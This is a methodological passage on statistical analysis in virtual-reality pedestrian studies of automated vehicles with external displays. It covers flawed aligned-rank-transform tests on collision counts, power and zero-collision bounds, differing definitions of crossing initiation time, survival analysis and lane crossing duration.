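The published standard deviations show that the software sometimes counted more than one collision in a crossing. If every crossing had either one collision or none, the standard deviations would be 0.30 with the eHMI and 0.34 without it, but the published values are 0.36 and 0.40. Together with the other published figures, these values imply that the 33 collisions took place in 27 or 28 crossings. Even so, nearly one crossing in ten included a collision, while the older French study of street crossing recorded seven in more than 6,500 trials. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that their participants would probably have been more careful on a real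 road.

They reported F(1, 23) = 71.15 and p < 0.001 for the effect of the eHMI. The F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation the conditions don't explain, and is around 1 when there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the eHMI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

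A simpler calculation gives a very different result, a p-value of about 0.5. If the eHMI made no difference, each of the 33 collisions would be equally likely to happen with it or without it, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 19 would occur 49% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 63% fewer collisions with the eHMI to 47% more. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats all 33 collisions as separate events, when the same people crossed repeatedly and some encounters were counted twice.

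No ordinary analysis of these counts could produce an F of 71. Each person's difference between the two conditions is a whole number, and the 24 differences add up to five. The differences would be most consistent if five people each had one fewer collision with the eHMI and the other 19 had no difference. Analysis of variance (ANOVA), the usual method for comparing averages in such designs, would then give F = 6.1.

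Other results in the paper also look suspicious. There were 22 collisions in mixed traffic and 11 in fully automated traffic, yet this much larger difference had an F of only 7.36. The coin-toss calculation gives p = 0.08 for it, so it is the more promising of the two findings. The effect of repeating the experiment over three days had p < 0.001, but Colley and colleagues found no significant differences between any two days.

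The study also included a browser version with 28 people in Germany and the United States, in which collisions were more frequent with the eHMI than without it, again with p < 0.001. The eHMI's effect could differ between the two versions, since walking and pressing keys are different tasks. But one would also expect highly significant results in opposite directions from a test that gives significant results even where there is no effect.

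### How ranking magnifies a single collision

The test was the aligned rank transform (ART), a method for data that don't follow the bell curve that ANOVA assumes. Ranking is a common remedy in that situation: the smallest value becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and extreme values lose their influence. But plain ranking can distort interactions, which are cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. ART tries to prevent this by adjusting the data before ranking them. To test the effect of an eHMI, it works as follows:

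1. Subtract from each value the average for its own combination of conditions, such as "no eHMI, day 1".
2. Add the estimated effect of the eHMI alone, which is the average for crossings with (or without) the eHMI minus the overall average.
3. Rank all the adjusted values. Equal values share the average of their ranks.
4. Run an ANOVA on the ranks and read off only the result for the eHMI.

The procedure then starts again from the original data for every other effect.

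A smaller design shows how this affects collision data. On each of three days, 24 people cross once with an eHMI and once without, making 144 crossings in total. Suppose exactly one of these crossings ends in a collision, on day 1 without the eHMI.

| Crossings | Number | Value after adjustment | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eHMI, day 1, no collision | 23 | −0.035 | 12 |
| With eHMI, any day, no collision | 72 | −0.007 | 59.5 |
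| No eHMI, days 2 and 3, no collision | 48 | +0.007 | 119.5 |
| No eHMI, day 1, collision | 1 | +0.965 | 144 |

The 143 crossings with identical outcomes should all have the same rank. The adjustment separates them by a few hundredths or less, and the ranking turns these differences into gaps of 50 or 60 places. The average rank is 85.5 without the eHMI and 59.5 with it. An ANOVA on these ranks gives F(1, 23) = 201, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. An ANOVA on the original counts gives F = 1.0 and p = 0.33, which is reasonable given that there was only one collision.

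Recruiting more people makes this worse, because every new crossing without a collision joins one of the artificial groups. Colley and colleagues' experiment had 12 combinations of conditions, so its zeros could split into even more groups.

### The dispute over the method

Statisticians have warned about this problem for years. In *The Aligned Rank Transform and discrete Variables*, Lüpsen (2016) simulated thousands of experiments with known effects and counted how often each method reported an effect that didn't exist. A sound test at the 5% level should do so in about 5% of cases. In one design with no real effects and skewed data limited to five values, the aligned rank transform (ART) gave false positives in 20% of experiments with 10 observations per combination and in 39% with 50. The rate stayed near 5% for continuous data from the same kind of distribution. Lüpsen concluded that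 researchers cannot use ART for counts, such as goals in a match. His simulated participants each took part in only one condition, but he expected the same problem when people take part in several.

Tsandilas and Casiez tested that case in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*. One of their simulations closely resembles a collision study. In it, 22 people each complete all 16 combinations of three factors, an event happens in 6% of trials, and none of the factors has any effect. ART gave a significant result in 69% to 78% of the simulated experiments, depending on the effect tested, compared with 4% to 6% for an ordinary ANOVA. When the event happened in 46% of trials, ART's false positive rate was still 20% to 23%. They recommend abandoning ART altogether.

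Elkin, Higgins and colleagues (2021) defend ART in *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests*, arguing that researchers can safely use it to test main effects and interactions when their data violate the assumptions of ANOVA. James Higgins helped to develop ART, and his co-author Jacob Wobbrock's free program ARTool made it popular. They acknowledged that the original version fails at comparing particular combinations of conditions, and they designed a new version to do this. In 72,000 simulated data sets, the new version's false positive rate averaged 5%, excluding one distribution with extreme outliers. It detected real differences in 60% of cases, compared with 46% for the standard *t*-test.

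These are advantages for some kinds of data, but Elkin and colleagues simulated only continuous measurements. Tsandilas and Casiez found that in skewed data, a real effect of one factor can produce a false effect of another. Elkin and colleagues could not have noticed this because they measured false positives only in data sets where no condition had any effect.

Some earlier work supports using ART on whole numbers. Tsandilas and Casiez cite Payton and colleagues (2006), who found false positive rates close to 5% when testing interactions in counts. Lüpsen cites another favourable study but points out that it had at most 10 observations per combination, too few for the problem to become obvious. Neither result justifies using ART to analyse collisions, because the test clearly failed when it gave F = 201 for a single event.

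The failure of the test does not show that the eHMI had no effect. The experiment contains too few collisions to tell.

### Tests that suit rare events

The simplest of several better methods is an exact test, which calculates the probability of each possible outcome directly, as in the coin-toss calculation. A version that accounts for repeated crossings by the same person starts from each person's difference in collisions between the two conditions. If the eHMI has no effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researcher counts how many of the possible combinations of signs give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

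For 14 against 19 collisions, this test can't give a p-value below 0.06, however the collisions were distributed among the 24 people. The lowest value comes from the pattern in which five people each had one collision fewer with the eHMI. All five differences then point the same way, which happens by chance in 2 of 32 cases if one counts both directions. (The ordinary ANOVA would give p = 0.02 for the same pattern, because its approximation is too optimistic when most differences are zero.)

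A mixed model can also take traffic, practice and other factors into account. The binomial version, which Tsandilas and Casiez suggest for yes-or-no outcomes, calculates the probability *p* that a crossing includes a collision:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + eHMI effect + traffic effect + day effect + personal tendency

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. The last term gives each participant their own level of risk, so the model doesn't count six crossings by one reckless person as evidence from six people. The result is an odds ratio with a confidence interval. An odds ratio of 0.5 for the eHMI would mean the eHMI halves the odds of a collision.

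A Poisson mixed model works the same way but predicts the number of collisions instead of the probability of one. It suits experiments in which people cross several times per trial or for different lengths of time. It assumes that one collision doesn't make another more likely, which is wrong if the software can count the same encounter twice. In a study like Colley and colleagues', it would be safer to record whether each crossing included any collision and use the binomial model.

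Neither model can give detailed results from so few collisions. The 33 collisions were spread over 12 combinations of eHMI, traffic and day, an average of fewer than three each. Colley and colleagues reported that the effect of the eHMI depended on both traffic and day, and that the eHMI did worse in mixed traffic on the last day. With 24 crossings in each combination, a single collision changes that combination's average by 0.04, more than the reported difference between crossings with and without an eHMI. If a combination has no collisions, the model may not produce a usable estimate for it. It is better to choose one comparison in advance and treat everything else as exploratory. Colley and colleagues have made their data and scripts available, so other researchers can rerun the analysis with a suitable test.

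### When there are no collisions

Many simulator studies record no collisions, but this doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the true probability of a collision is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper limit on *p*, so a study with no collisions is still consistent with any risk below it.

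For the 1,279 collision-free trials in the linked simulators at Leeds, the upper limit on the collision rate is 3/1,279, or about one collision in 430 trials. If there were no collisions in 144 crossings, half as many as in the main experiment by Colley and colleagues, the limit would be 2%, or one in 48. At that rate, a pedestrian who crossed a real road four times a day would collide with a car every 12 days on average.

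The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated trials by the same person aren't. Counting people instead of trials is more cautious. None of the 32 pedestrians at Leeds had a collision, so up to about 9% of pedestrians could still have one during such a session.

Zero collisions in one condition don't prove that it is safer than another. With equal numbers of crossings, a split of 0 to 5 gives p = 0.06 in the coin-toss calculation. The difference is significant only if the other condition has at least six collisions.

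### How many collisions a comparison needs

The precision of a comparison depends far more on the number of collisions than on the number of crossings. Suppose an eHMI halves the collision rate, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result, the usual target for statistical power. Let *C* be the expected number of collisions without the eHMI. With the same number of crossings, the expected number with the eHMI is *C*/2, so the expected difference is also *C*/2.

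Counts of rare events vary by chance with a variance about equal to their expected value, so the variance of the difference is *C* + *C*/2, or 1.5*C*. For 80% power, the expected difference has to be 2.8 times its standard deviation (1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for the power):

*C*/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5*C*)

*C* = 4 × 2.8² × 1.5 ≈ 47

The study therefore needs about 47 expected collisions without the eHMI and 23 or 24 with it. Colley and colleagues observed 19 collisions in 144 crossings without an eHMI. At that rate, 47 collisions would take about 356 crossings per condition. Each participant crossed six times per condition, so they would have needed 60 participants instead of 24. With 24, their chance of detecting a halving of collisions was a little over 40%.

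Detecting a smaller effect takes a far larger study. If the eHMI prevents about a quarter of collisions, as the drop from 19 to 14 would suggest, the study would need about 250 participants by the same calculation, enough to expect 197 collisions without the eHMI. It would need to be larger still if participants were careful and rarely collided. At the collision rate in the French experiment, detecting a halving of collisions would take about 44,000 trials per condition. Even if each person completed 98 trials, half in each condition, the study would need about 900 people.

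These figures are minimums because they assume that every collision is a separate event. They also show why a standard sample-size calculation can mislead. For their browser studies, Colley and colleagues calculated that 20 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect with an ANOVA. That may be adequate for ratings of trust or mental effort, where every crossing yields a usable score, but it may be too few for collision counts, because most crossings end without a collision.

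## Measuring crossing initiation time

Researchers define the start and end of crossing initiation time (CIT) in different ways, so the same crossing could have a CIT of 1.7 s in one paper and 9.2 s in another.

### Where the clock starts and stops

In the French ageing studies, the clock started when the rear of the first car cleared the pedestrian's path. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing in the dark*, a study of older pedestrians at night, still use this definition, which requires a first car. Wilbrink and Oehl (2026), in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, had no first car and counted from the start of the trial. Feng, Farah and van Arem (2023), in *Effect of eHMI on pedestrian road crossing behavior in shared space*, counted from the moment the participant first saw the AV, as recorded by an eye tracker in the headset. Faas, Mattes and colleagues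 (2020), in *Efficient Paradigm to Measure Street-Crossing Onset Time of Pedestrians*, started the clock when the vehicle began to yield. An eHMI often lights up at that moment, so researchers can also count from the light, provided the software logs when it would have come on in trials without one.

The event that ends the interval also varies. Wilbrink and Oehl's participants pressed a button and took a step forward, while Faas and colleagues' participants watched filmed cars and stepped off a marked "sidewalk". With continuous tracking, a program can detect when the person's forward speed passes a threshold or when they enter the lane.

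The table below applies these definitions to one invented trial. A participant stands half a metre back from the lane, a first car passes, and the AV behind it yields and lights its eHMI as it starts to brake. Times in brackets are measured from the start of the trial, and each cell gives the CIT.

| Clock starts when | Button press (8.2 s) | Forward speed passes 0.3 m/s (8.6 s) | First foot lifts (8.9 s) | Entry into the lane (9.2 s) |
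|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial begins (0.0 s) | 8.2 s | 8.6 s | 8.9 s | 9.2 s |
| The person first sees the AV (4.4 s) | 3.8 s | 4.2 s | 4.5 s | 4.8 s |
| The first car clears the path (5.0 s) | 3.2 s | 3.6 s | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |
| The eHMI lights up (6.5 s) | 1.7 s | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | 2.7 s |

If a better eHMI made this person start moving half a second sooner, CIT would fall by 29% on the shortest of these measures and by 5% on the longest. A percentage change in CIT therefore means little unless the paper states the events that start and end the measurement.

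### Finding the first step

The parts of a pedestrian's body start moving at different times. Kalantarov, Riemer and Oron-Gilad (2017), in *Pedestrians' road crossing decisions and body parts' movements*, tracked people as they set off across a simulated road. According to Kooijman's (2018) summary of their results in *The Detection of Pedestrian Crossing Behaviour*, the head moves first, followed by the shoulders, arms, hips and knees. The ankle of the standing leg moves last, 0.80 to 0.95 s after the head. A headset can therefore register a start almost a second before a sensor on that ankle does. This can distort comparisons between studies that use different sensors, but it doesn't matter within a study that uses one sensor throughout.

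A headset also moves when the participant isn't walking. Suppose the participant in the invented trial leaned forward at 7.0 s to look along the road, straightened up and then set off. The lane begins 0.50 m in front of the starting position.

| Time | Forward position of the headset | Speed over the next 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 s | 0.00 m | 0.20 m/s |
| 7.2 s | 0.04 m | 0.55 m/s |
| 7.4 s | 0.15 m | 0.25 m/s |
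| 7.6 s | 0.20 m | −0.40 m/s |
| 7.8 s | 0.12 m | −0.40 m/s |
| 8.0 s | 0.04 m | −0.20 m/s |
| 8.2 s | 0.00 m | 0.00 m/s |
| 8.4 s | 0.00 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 8.6 s | 0.03 m | 0.40 m/s |
| 8.8 s | 0.11 m | 0.70 m/s |
| 9.0 s | 0.25 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 9.2 s | 0.45 m | 1.25 m/s |

A program that looks for the first speed above 0.3 m/s finds a start at 7.2 s, when the participant was only leaning. Searching backward is more reliable. The program first finds the entry into the lane that led to a completed crossing, then goes back to the last time the speed rose above the threshold. Here that gives a start at 8.6 s, which is 1.4 s later.

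If someone steps into the lane, retreats and crosses later, the backward search finds only the successful attempt. The retreat may mean the person misjudged the car, so the researcher should log it as a separate event.

Kooijman tried to count such false starts automatically in the motion-suit experiment later published with Happee and de Winter. Participants waited a short way back from the kerb. Some walked up to it before the AV began to brake, and others stood still until they crossed. In one example, the program found several starts within two seconds for the same ankle, so Kooijman dropped start times from the statistical tests and compared the group's average forward speed at every instant.

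When the cars were 20 m apart, a text sign on the AV significantly raised pedestrians' average speed between 2.4 and 3.8 s after the AV began to brake. At 2.4 s, the average was 0.28 m/s with the sign and 0.11 m/s without it. An average of 0.28 m/s could mean that everyone was moving slowly, or that a fifth of the pedestrians were walking at 1.4 m/s and the rest were standing still. The method can't show whether, with the sign, more people had started or the same number were walking faster.

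Defining crossing initiation as entry into the lane avoids most of these problems, unless participants stand so close to the line that leaning forward puts the headset over it. In *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions*, 18 participants stood with their backs to the road until the AV was 40 m from the crosswalk, then turned round and walked toward the crosswalk. The AV was farther away when they entered the lane if it had a light bar that turned green before it stopped than if it had no light bar. It was also farther away if it braked at 0.9 m/s² instead of 1.8 m/s².

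The paper treats both differences as earlier crossings. That is right for the light bar, because under identical braking a greater distance always means an earlier time. When the braking styles differ, a greater distance doesn't necessarily mean an earlier crossing. To stop at the crosswalk from 30 km/h, the gentle car has to begin braking about 39 m away and the other car about 19 m away. If a pedestrian enters the lane at the same time in both cases, 4.5 s after the car passes the 40 m mark, the gentle car will be about 11 m from the crosswalk and the other about 6 m.

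### When the starting event changes the comparison

Starting the clock a fixed amount earlier or later changes every CIT by the same amount, so the differences between conditions stay the same. Wilbrink and Oehl's study at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is an example. Forty people aged 20 to 43 wore a headset and stood at the edge of a shared space, a low-speed area without marked crossings where vehicles and pedestrians have equal rights. AVs approached from both sides at 20 km/h.

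The AVs had no signal, a band of cyan light that pulsed when they were yielding, an augmented reality (AR) signal, or both the light band and the AR signal. The AR signal imitated what a pedestrian might see through smart glasses. It showed the AV's planned path on the road and, once the AV began to brake, a white line where the AV would stop.

In trials where both AVs yielded, they started 60 m away and braked at 1 m/s² from 20 m away. They began braking 7.2 s into the trial and stopped at about 12.8 s. Subtracting these times from the published average crossing initiation times shows what participants were waiting for.

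| Signal | CIT from the start of the trial | From the start of braking | From when the AVs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.92 s | 6.7 s | +1.2 s |
| Light band | 12.69 s | 5.5 s | −0.1 s |
| AR | 11.46 s | 4.3 s | −1.3 s |
| Light band and AR | 11.48 s | 4.3 s | −1.3 s |

Without a signal, people started crossing about a second after the AVs had stopped. With the light band they started just as the AVs stopped, and with AR more than a second before that. Compared with no signal, AR shortened crossing initiation time (CIT) by 2.46 s regardless of when timing began, but this is 18% of the CIT measured from the start of the trial and 37% of the CIT measured from the start of braking.

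Participants had seen videos explaining each signal and were told to imagine that their train left in two minutes. Each average includes only one crossing per person, because Wilbrink and Oehl analysed CIT only when both AVs yielded. The results show how soon people began crossing when the AVs were going to stop, but not whether they would have waited for an AV that wasn't.

Wilbrink and Oehl also excluded two people who started crossing before the AVs began to brake. The AVs were almost 11 s away at the start of the trial, so crossing immediately was not unreasonable. The averages therefore describe only pedestrians who wait to see what a vehicle does.

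The starting event can alter the comparison if it depends on what the participant does. In Feng, Farah and van Arem's experiment, timing started when participants first saw the AV, but about a third to a half of the 54 participants, depending on the eHMI, set off before looking at it. Their CIT was therefore negative, and the averages ranged from −0.55 to −0.02 s.

A negative crossing initiation time reflected good anticipation of the gap in the French studies. In the shared space, it may instead mean that the pedestrian stepped out without looking, or that they had noticed the AV in their peripheral vision, which an eye tracker doesn't register.

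Negative crossing initiation times belong in the analysis, whichever event starts the clock, because setting them to zero or deleting them misrepresents the pedestrians who started earliest. Researchers often take logarithms of reaction times, but this is impossible with negative values.

The eHMI, a green pedestrian symbol or a projected zebra crossing, had no significant effect on CIT. An effect was very unlikely because participants set off after 1.3 to 1.5 s on average, well before the signal appeared. The AV approached from 30 m away at 15 km/h and displayed the signal only when it was 5.6 m from the participant, about 6.9 s into the trial.

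Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, added a straight street, a second braking style and trials in which two participants crossed together. (The number of participants, their mean age and their questionnaire scores match those of the 2023 paper exactly, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.) They timed the same crossings with two clocks, which gave different results:

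- Counting from the first look at the AV, people started 0.36 s later at a T-junction than on the straight street.
- Counting from the start of the trial, the street layout made no significant difference, but the AV's braking style did. In pairs, the person farther from the AV also waited about 0.2 s longer for every metre between the two participants.

The 0.36 s may therefore have more to do with when people looked at the AV than with when they started walking. The eHMI had no significant effect on either measure.

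Both statistical models also use the distance between the AV and the pedestrian at the start of crossing as a predictor. This is circular because the AV always approaches from the same distance, so anyone who starts crossing sooner does so when the AV is farther away. The finding that people hesitated less when the AV was farther away therefore follows largely from the set-up.

### Early and late starters

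When a car yields, start times tend to form two clusters, because some people go as soon as the gap opens and others wait until the car is clearly stopping. An overall average can fall between the clusters, at a time when hardly anyone starts. Lee, Madigan and colleagues therefore analysed early and late starts separately. They counted a start as early if the car had not yet slowed to two thirds of its initial speed.

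Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 took part in the CAVE at Leeds, in simulated day and night conditions. Two cars approached at 25 or 30 mph with a gap of 3 or 5 s. The second car yielded in half the trials, braking from 30 m away, and in half of those a pulsing light band came on as it began to brake. Participants knew that the light meant the car was yielding.

| Yielding trials | Early starts | Late starts |
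|---|---|---|
| Mean CIT in 3 s gaps | 0.32 s | 5.48 s |
| Mean CIT in 5 s gaps | 0.56 s | 7.86 s |
| Effect of the light band | No significant effect | 0.58 s sooner |
| Older compared with younger participants | No significant difference | 1.08 s later |

The light band had no effect on early starts because it came on too late. In the 5 s gaps, the car began to brake 2.3 to 2.8 s after the gap opened, long after most early starters had set off. Late starters saw the light and used it. In the statistical model, the light band made them start about 0.4 s sooner by day and 0.7 s sooner at night.

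The choice of starting event also explains most of the difference between the gaps. According to the model, late starters set off 2.03 s later in the 5 s gaps than in the 3 s gaps. But the car was two seconds farther away in the longer gaps, so it also began to brake 2.0 s later. The difference almost disappears when initiation time is measured from the start of braking.

Age had opposite effects depending on whether the car yielded. When it kept going, older participants who crossed started sooner than younger ones, as in the French studies. The average times were 0.44 s and 0.50 s, but the estimated gap was 0.24 s in the model, which allows for differences between individuals. When the car yielded and people waited, the older group waited longer, so a single average for older pedestrians would mix two different responses.

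When the data are split into early and late starts, a signal can raise the late group's average even though it delayed no one. This can happen if the signal prompts the quickest people in the late group to start early, leaving only the slower ones in that group. Reporting the share of early starts in each condition shows this shift.

### People who never start

When the second car didn't yield, participants in the Leeds study crossed in 14% of the 3 s gaps and 56% of the 5 s gaps. The mean CIT was 0.38 s for the 106 crossings in 3 s gaps and 0.56 s for the 411 crossings in 5 s gaps. Only people willing to take a very short gap contributed to the first mean, so part of the difference may reflect who crossed rather than how quickly any one person would start in each gap.

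Averaging crossing initiation time over only the people who crossed can even make an effect appear reversed. Suppose ten people take part in 12 s trials with and without an eHMI.

| Participants | Start without eHMI | Start with eHMI |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2, 3, 4, 5 s | 1, 2, 3, 4 s |
| E, F, G, H | Not within 12 s | 7, 8, 9, 10 s |
| I, J | Not within 12 s | Not within 12 s |

Eight people start sooner with the eHMI, and nobody starts later. Yet the mean CIT of those who cross rises from 3.5 to 5.5 s, because it now includes the long times of four hesitant people who cross only with the eHMI.

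The missing times are censored because the trial ended before the person started crossing, so we know only that the wait exceeded 12 s. The simplest remedy is to count each missing time as 12 s and report the mean wait within the first 12 s. This mean falls from 8.6 to 6.8 s, which is the right direction. The method works only if the researcher observed everyone for the full 12 s.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can also handle unequal observation times. Suppose that in the condition without an eHMI the headset lost track of participant E after 3.5 s. E had not started by then, and nobody knows what E would have done next. The Kaplan–Meier method keeps E in the calculation up to that point:

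| Time | Still waiting just before | Number who start | Share of them who keep waiting | Estimated share of everyone still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 s | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 s | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 5 s | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 57% |

Each figure in the last column is the previous one multiplied by the share who keep waiting. Between 3 and 4 s, the number waiting falls by two because one participant started crossing and another was lost because of the headset. An estimated 57% are still waiting at 12 s. Counting E as a refusal would give 60%, and deleting E would give 56%. The median CIT, the time by which half the group has started, is therefore more than 12 s without the eHMI. With the eHMI, it is 7 s.

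Researchers measure the effect by comparing hazards, the rates at which people who are still waiting start to cross. In the original data, excluding the lost recording, four people started during a total of 86 s of waiting without the eHMI, or 0.047 starts per second. With it, eight people started during 68 s of waiting, or 0.118 per second. The hazard ratio is about 2.5, so at any moment someone still waiting is about two and a half times as likely to start crossing if the car has an eHMI.

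That calculation assumes that the hazard stays constant throughout the trial. The more common Cox model lets it rise and fall:

hazard at time *t* = baseline hazard at time *t* × e^(*b* × eHMI)

Here eHMI is 1 if the car has one and 0 if not, and e^*b* is the hazard ratio. The model assumes this ratio is constant over time, which is wrong if the eHMI lights up partway through the trial, since it can't affect anyone before then. In that case, the researcher can measure time from when it lights up, including only people who are still waiting, or switch the eHMI variable from 0 to 1 at that moment. If each person crosses several times, the model also needs a term for differences between people.

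Censoring assumes the person could still have started crossing later. That is reasonable when the experimenter ends a trial after 12 s, but not when a car that doesn't yield reaches the crossing path, because the gap has closed. A refused gap counts as a rejection when calculating gap acceptance, and the survival curve for that gap should end when the gap closes.

Several older studies applied survival analysis to crossing. *DeepWait* (2019) fitted a Cox model to waiting times in traffic with and without AVs, then used a neural network to capture nonlinear effects. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) took a similar approach and found that people waited longer when AVs were present.

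However, the method is easy to misuse. In *Analysis of distracted pedestrians' waiting time*, Kalatian, Sobhani and Farooq had 42 people cross a virtual street undistracted, while playing a maze game on a phone, and while playing the game with flashing lights on the crosswalk. Trials timed out after 60 s. They treated the data as uncensored, reasoning that everyone eventually crosses, but they recorded trials that timed out, and only 61% to 77% of crossings succeeded.

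Their results are hard to reconcile. The average wait rose from 18 s without the phone to 21 s with it, yet the Cox model gave a hazard ratio of about 22 for the phone, which would mean much shorter waits. The model contains variables that don't exist without a phone, such as the time spent solving a maze, so its phone effect doesn't compare otherwise similar trials. Other variables, such as how long the crossing took, are known only after the wait is over. A model of waiting time should use only information available while the person is still waiting.

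### What a shorter time means

A shorter CIT shows that people committed to crossing sooner. They may have recognised earlier that the car was stopping, or they may have been willing to cross on weaker evidence. Lee, Madigan and colleagues accept that a shorter time can reflect either understanding and justified trust or too much reliance on the light band. A shorter time also doesn't necessarily mean that people feel safer. The light band in that study shortened late starts but didn't significantly raise safety ratings.

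Faas and colleagues used their version of CIT as an index of traffic flow, since a car that has stopped for a pedestrian can leave sooner if the pedestrian starts crossing sooner. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) treats a short wait as a possible sign of danger. In its virtual street, a car in the near lane kept going while an AV in the next lane yielded and displayed an eHMI. The study counted pedestrians as misled if the time they spent looking at the near car and the time they waited both fell below thresholds taken from trials without an eHMI. By that criterion, an eHMI could shorten waiting times by distracting people from the approaching car.

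Trials in which the signal is wrong can help distinguish understanding the signal from relying on it too much. At the end of each block in the Leeds study, the light came on but the car kept going at 30 mph, with a gap of 3 s. The false signal didn't significantly change how many people crossed. One of these 58 trials with younger participants ended in a collision (1.7%). Lee, Madigan and colleagues compare this with four collisions (0.43%) without the light.

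The denominator of the lower figure appears to include non-yielding trials at every speed and gap, although the collisions came from the plot of trials at 30 mph with a 3 s gap. Younger participants had four collisions in 232 such trials, which is also 1.7%. There is no sign in this comparison that the light made people careless, but 92 false signals across both age groups are too few to rule it out.

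## Measuring lane crossing duration

Lane crossing duration is the time from when a pedestrian enters a lane to when they leave it, including any stops, so crossing a two-lane road gives two durations. Many researchers instead report a walking time that excludes stops, or a total crossing time that includes the wait at the kerb.

### Entering and leaving a lane

The researcher has to decide which part of the pedestrian's body must cross the lane markings for a lane crossing to start and end. If the software tracks only the headset, someone walking at 1.4 m/s spends 2.5 s in a 3.5 m lane. If it treats the person as a cylinder half a metre across and counts the time when any part of the cylinder is in the lane, the same walk takes 2.9 s. The cylinder is also in two adjacent lanes at once for 0.36 s, so the lane durations add up to more than the time spent on the road.

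Pedestrians sometimes turn back before they have fully crossed a lane. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, summarise field research in which pedestrians went back to the kerb when a gap looked too small, and ran forward or stepped back when a car came too close. If someone steps into a lane, retreats after 0.8 s and later crosses in 2.5 s, they are exposed to traffic for up to 3.3 s, but the completed crossing takes only 2.5 s. It is best to record both figures.

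### Splitting the time into distance, speed and stops

The time in a lane depends on how far the person walks, how fast they walk and how long they stand still:

lane crossing duration = distance walked ÷ walking speed + time stopped

The distance is the width of the lane if people walk straight across. Someone who crosses a 3.5 m lane at 30 degrees to the straight path walks 4.0 m and needs 2.9 s instead of 2.5 s. The researcher has to measure speed in the lane itself, because people walk faster there. Participants in *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* walked 0.16 m/s faster while crossing than on the pavement, which shortens a 3.5 m crossing by 0.22 s. To count stops, the researcher also needs to define them, for example as a speed below 0.3 m/s for at least half a second.

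Suppose two participants cross a road with two 3.5 m lanes and walk at 1.4 m/s whenever they are moving. A car in the near lane brakes for them and stops 7.0 s after the trial begins. A car in the far lane doesn't yield and passes at 10.5 s. Participant A sets off after the near car has stopped. Participant B sets off while the near car is still braking, walks to the line between the lanes and waits there for the far car to pass.

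| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the kerb | 9.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Near lane: walking | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Near lane: stopped | 0 s | 5.0 s |
| Far lane: walking | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Total crossing time | 14.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Time on the road | 5.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Time in the path of a moving car | 0 s | 1.4 s |

Both pedestrians take 14.0 s, but B spends 10.0 s on the road, twice as long as A. The last row counts only the time spent in the strip of road that a moving car is about to drive over. B walks across the near car's path before the car has stopped, which takes 1.4 s because the car is 1.95 m wide. If the car had stopped before B set off, B would have spent no time in the path of a moving car, but the same time on the road.

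### Where the time goes on a four-lane road

*Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (Zou, Ogle and colleagues, 2023) measured waiting and walking separately on a much wider road. Fifty people wearing wireless headsets crossed four 3.35 m lanes, without a crosswalk, to pick up food from a restaurant. The road either was undivided, had a turning lane down the middle, or had a raised median where pedestrians could wait.

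Zou and colleagues measured the wait at the kerb from when the participant turned toward the road to when they left the kerb. They measured the wait in the middle in a similar way and subtracted both from the total to get the walking time. Over 1,331 crossings, participants spent an average of 6.06 s at the kerb, 4.26 s in the middle and 11.50 s walking, or 21.82 s altogether. Combining these averages with the published differences between the roads gives approximate figures for each road:

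| | No divider | Turning lane | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the kerb | 6.7 s | 5.9 s | 5.5 s |
| Waiting in the middle | 0.7 s | 5.4 s | 6.6 s |
| Walking | 11.9 s | 11.4 s | 11.2 s |
| Total | 19.3 s | 22.8 s | 23.3 s |

Participants had the shortest total time on the undivided road, but they spent longer walking among the traffic there than on the other roads. They saved time by hardly stopping in the middle, where they had no refuge. Zou and colleagues had expected the undivided road to have the shortest walking time. They suggest that people slowed down because they were still making decisions as they walked. The definitions of walking and waiting may also have contributed, since a short pause is easier to recognise as waiting on a median than between two lanes of traffic.

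The AVs' signals changed the waiting times but not the walking time. A yellow light meant that the AV had detected the pedestrians and would give way if they moved into its path. Compared with no signal, it shortened the wait at the kerb by 1.77 s and the wait in the middle by 1.58 s. In another condition, some AVs drove in groups that showed a blue light and never stopped. Participants then waited about 2 s longer in each place than with the yellow light alone, although the AVs' driving could explain this as much as the blue light. Walking times in the three conditions differed by at most 0.2 s, which was not significant.

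This suggests the signals affected when people started crossing but not how they walked. However, if someone stepped into the first lane and went back, Zou and colleagues counted all of that time as waiting at the kerb. A signal that led people to step out too early could therefore have increased their exposure to traffic without changing the measured walking time.

### Lane times over three days

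The headset experiment in which Colley and colleagues counted collisions over three days also gives separate times for each lane.

| Part of the crossing | Average time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| On the pavement before crossing | 10.83 s | 56% |
| First lane | 3.03 s | 16% |
| Second lane | 2.52 s | 13% |
| Remainder | 3.01 s | 16% |
| Total | 19.39 s | |

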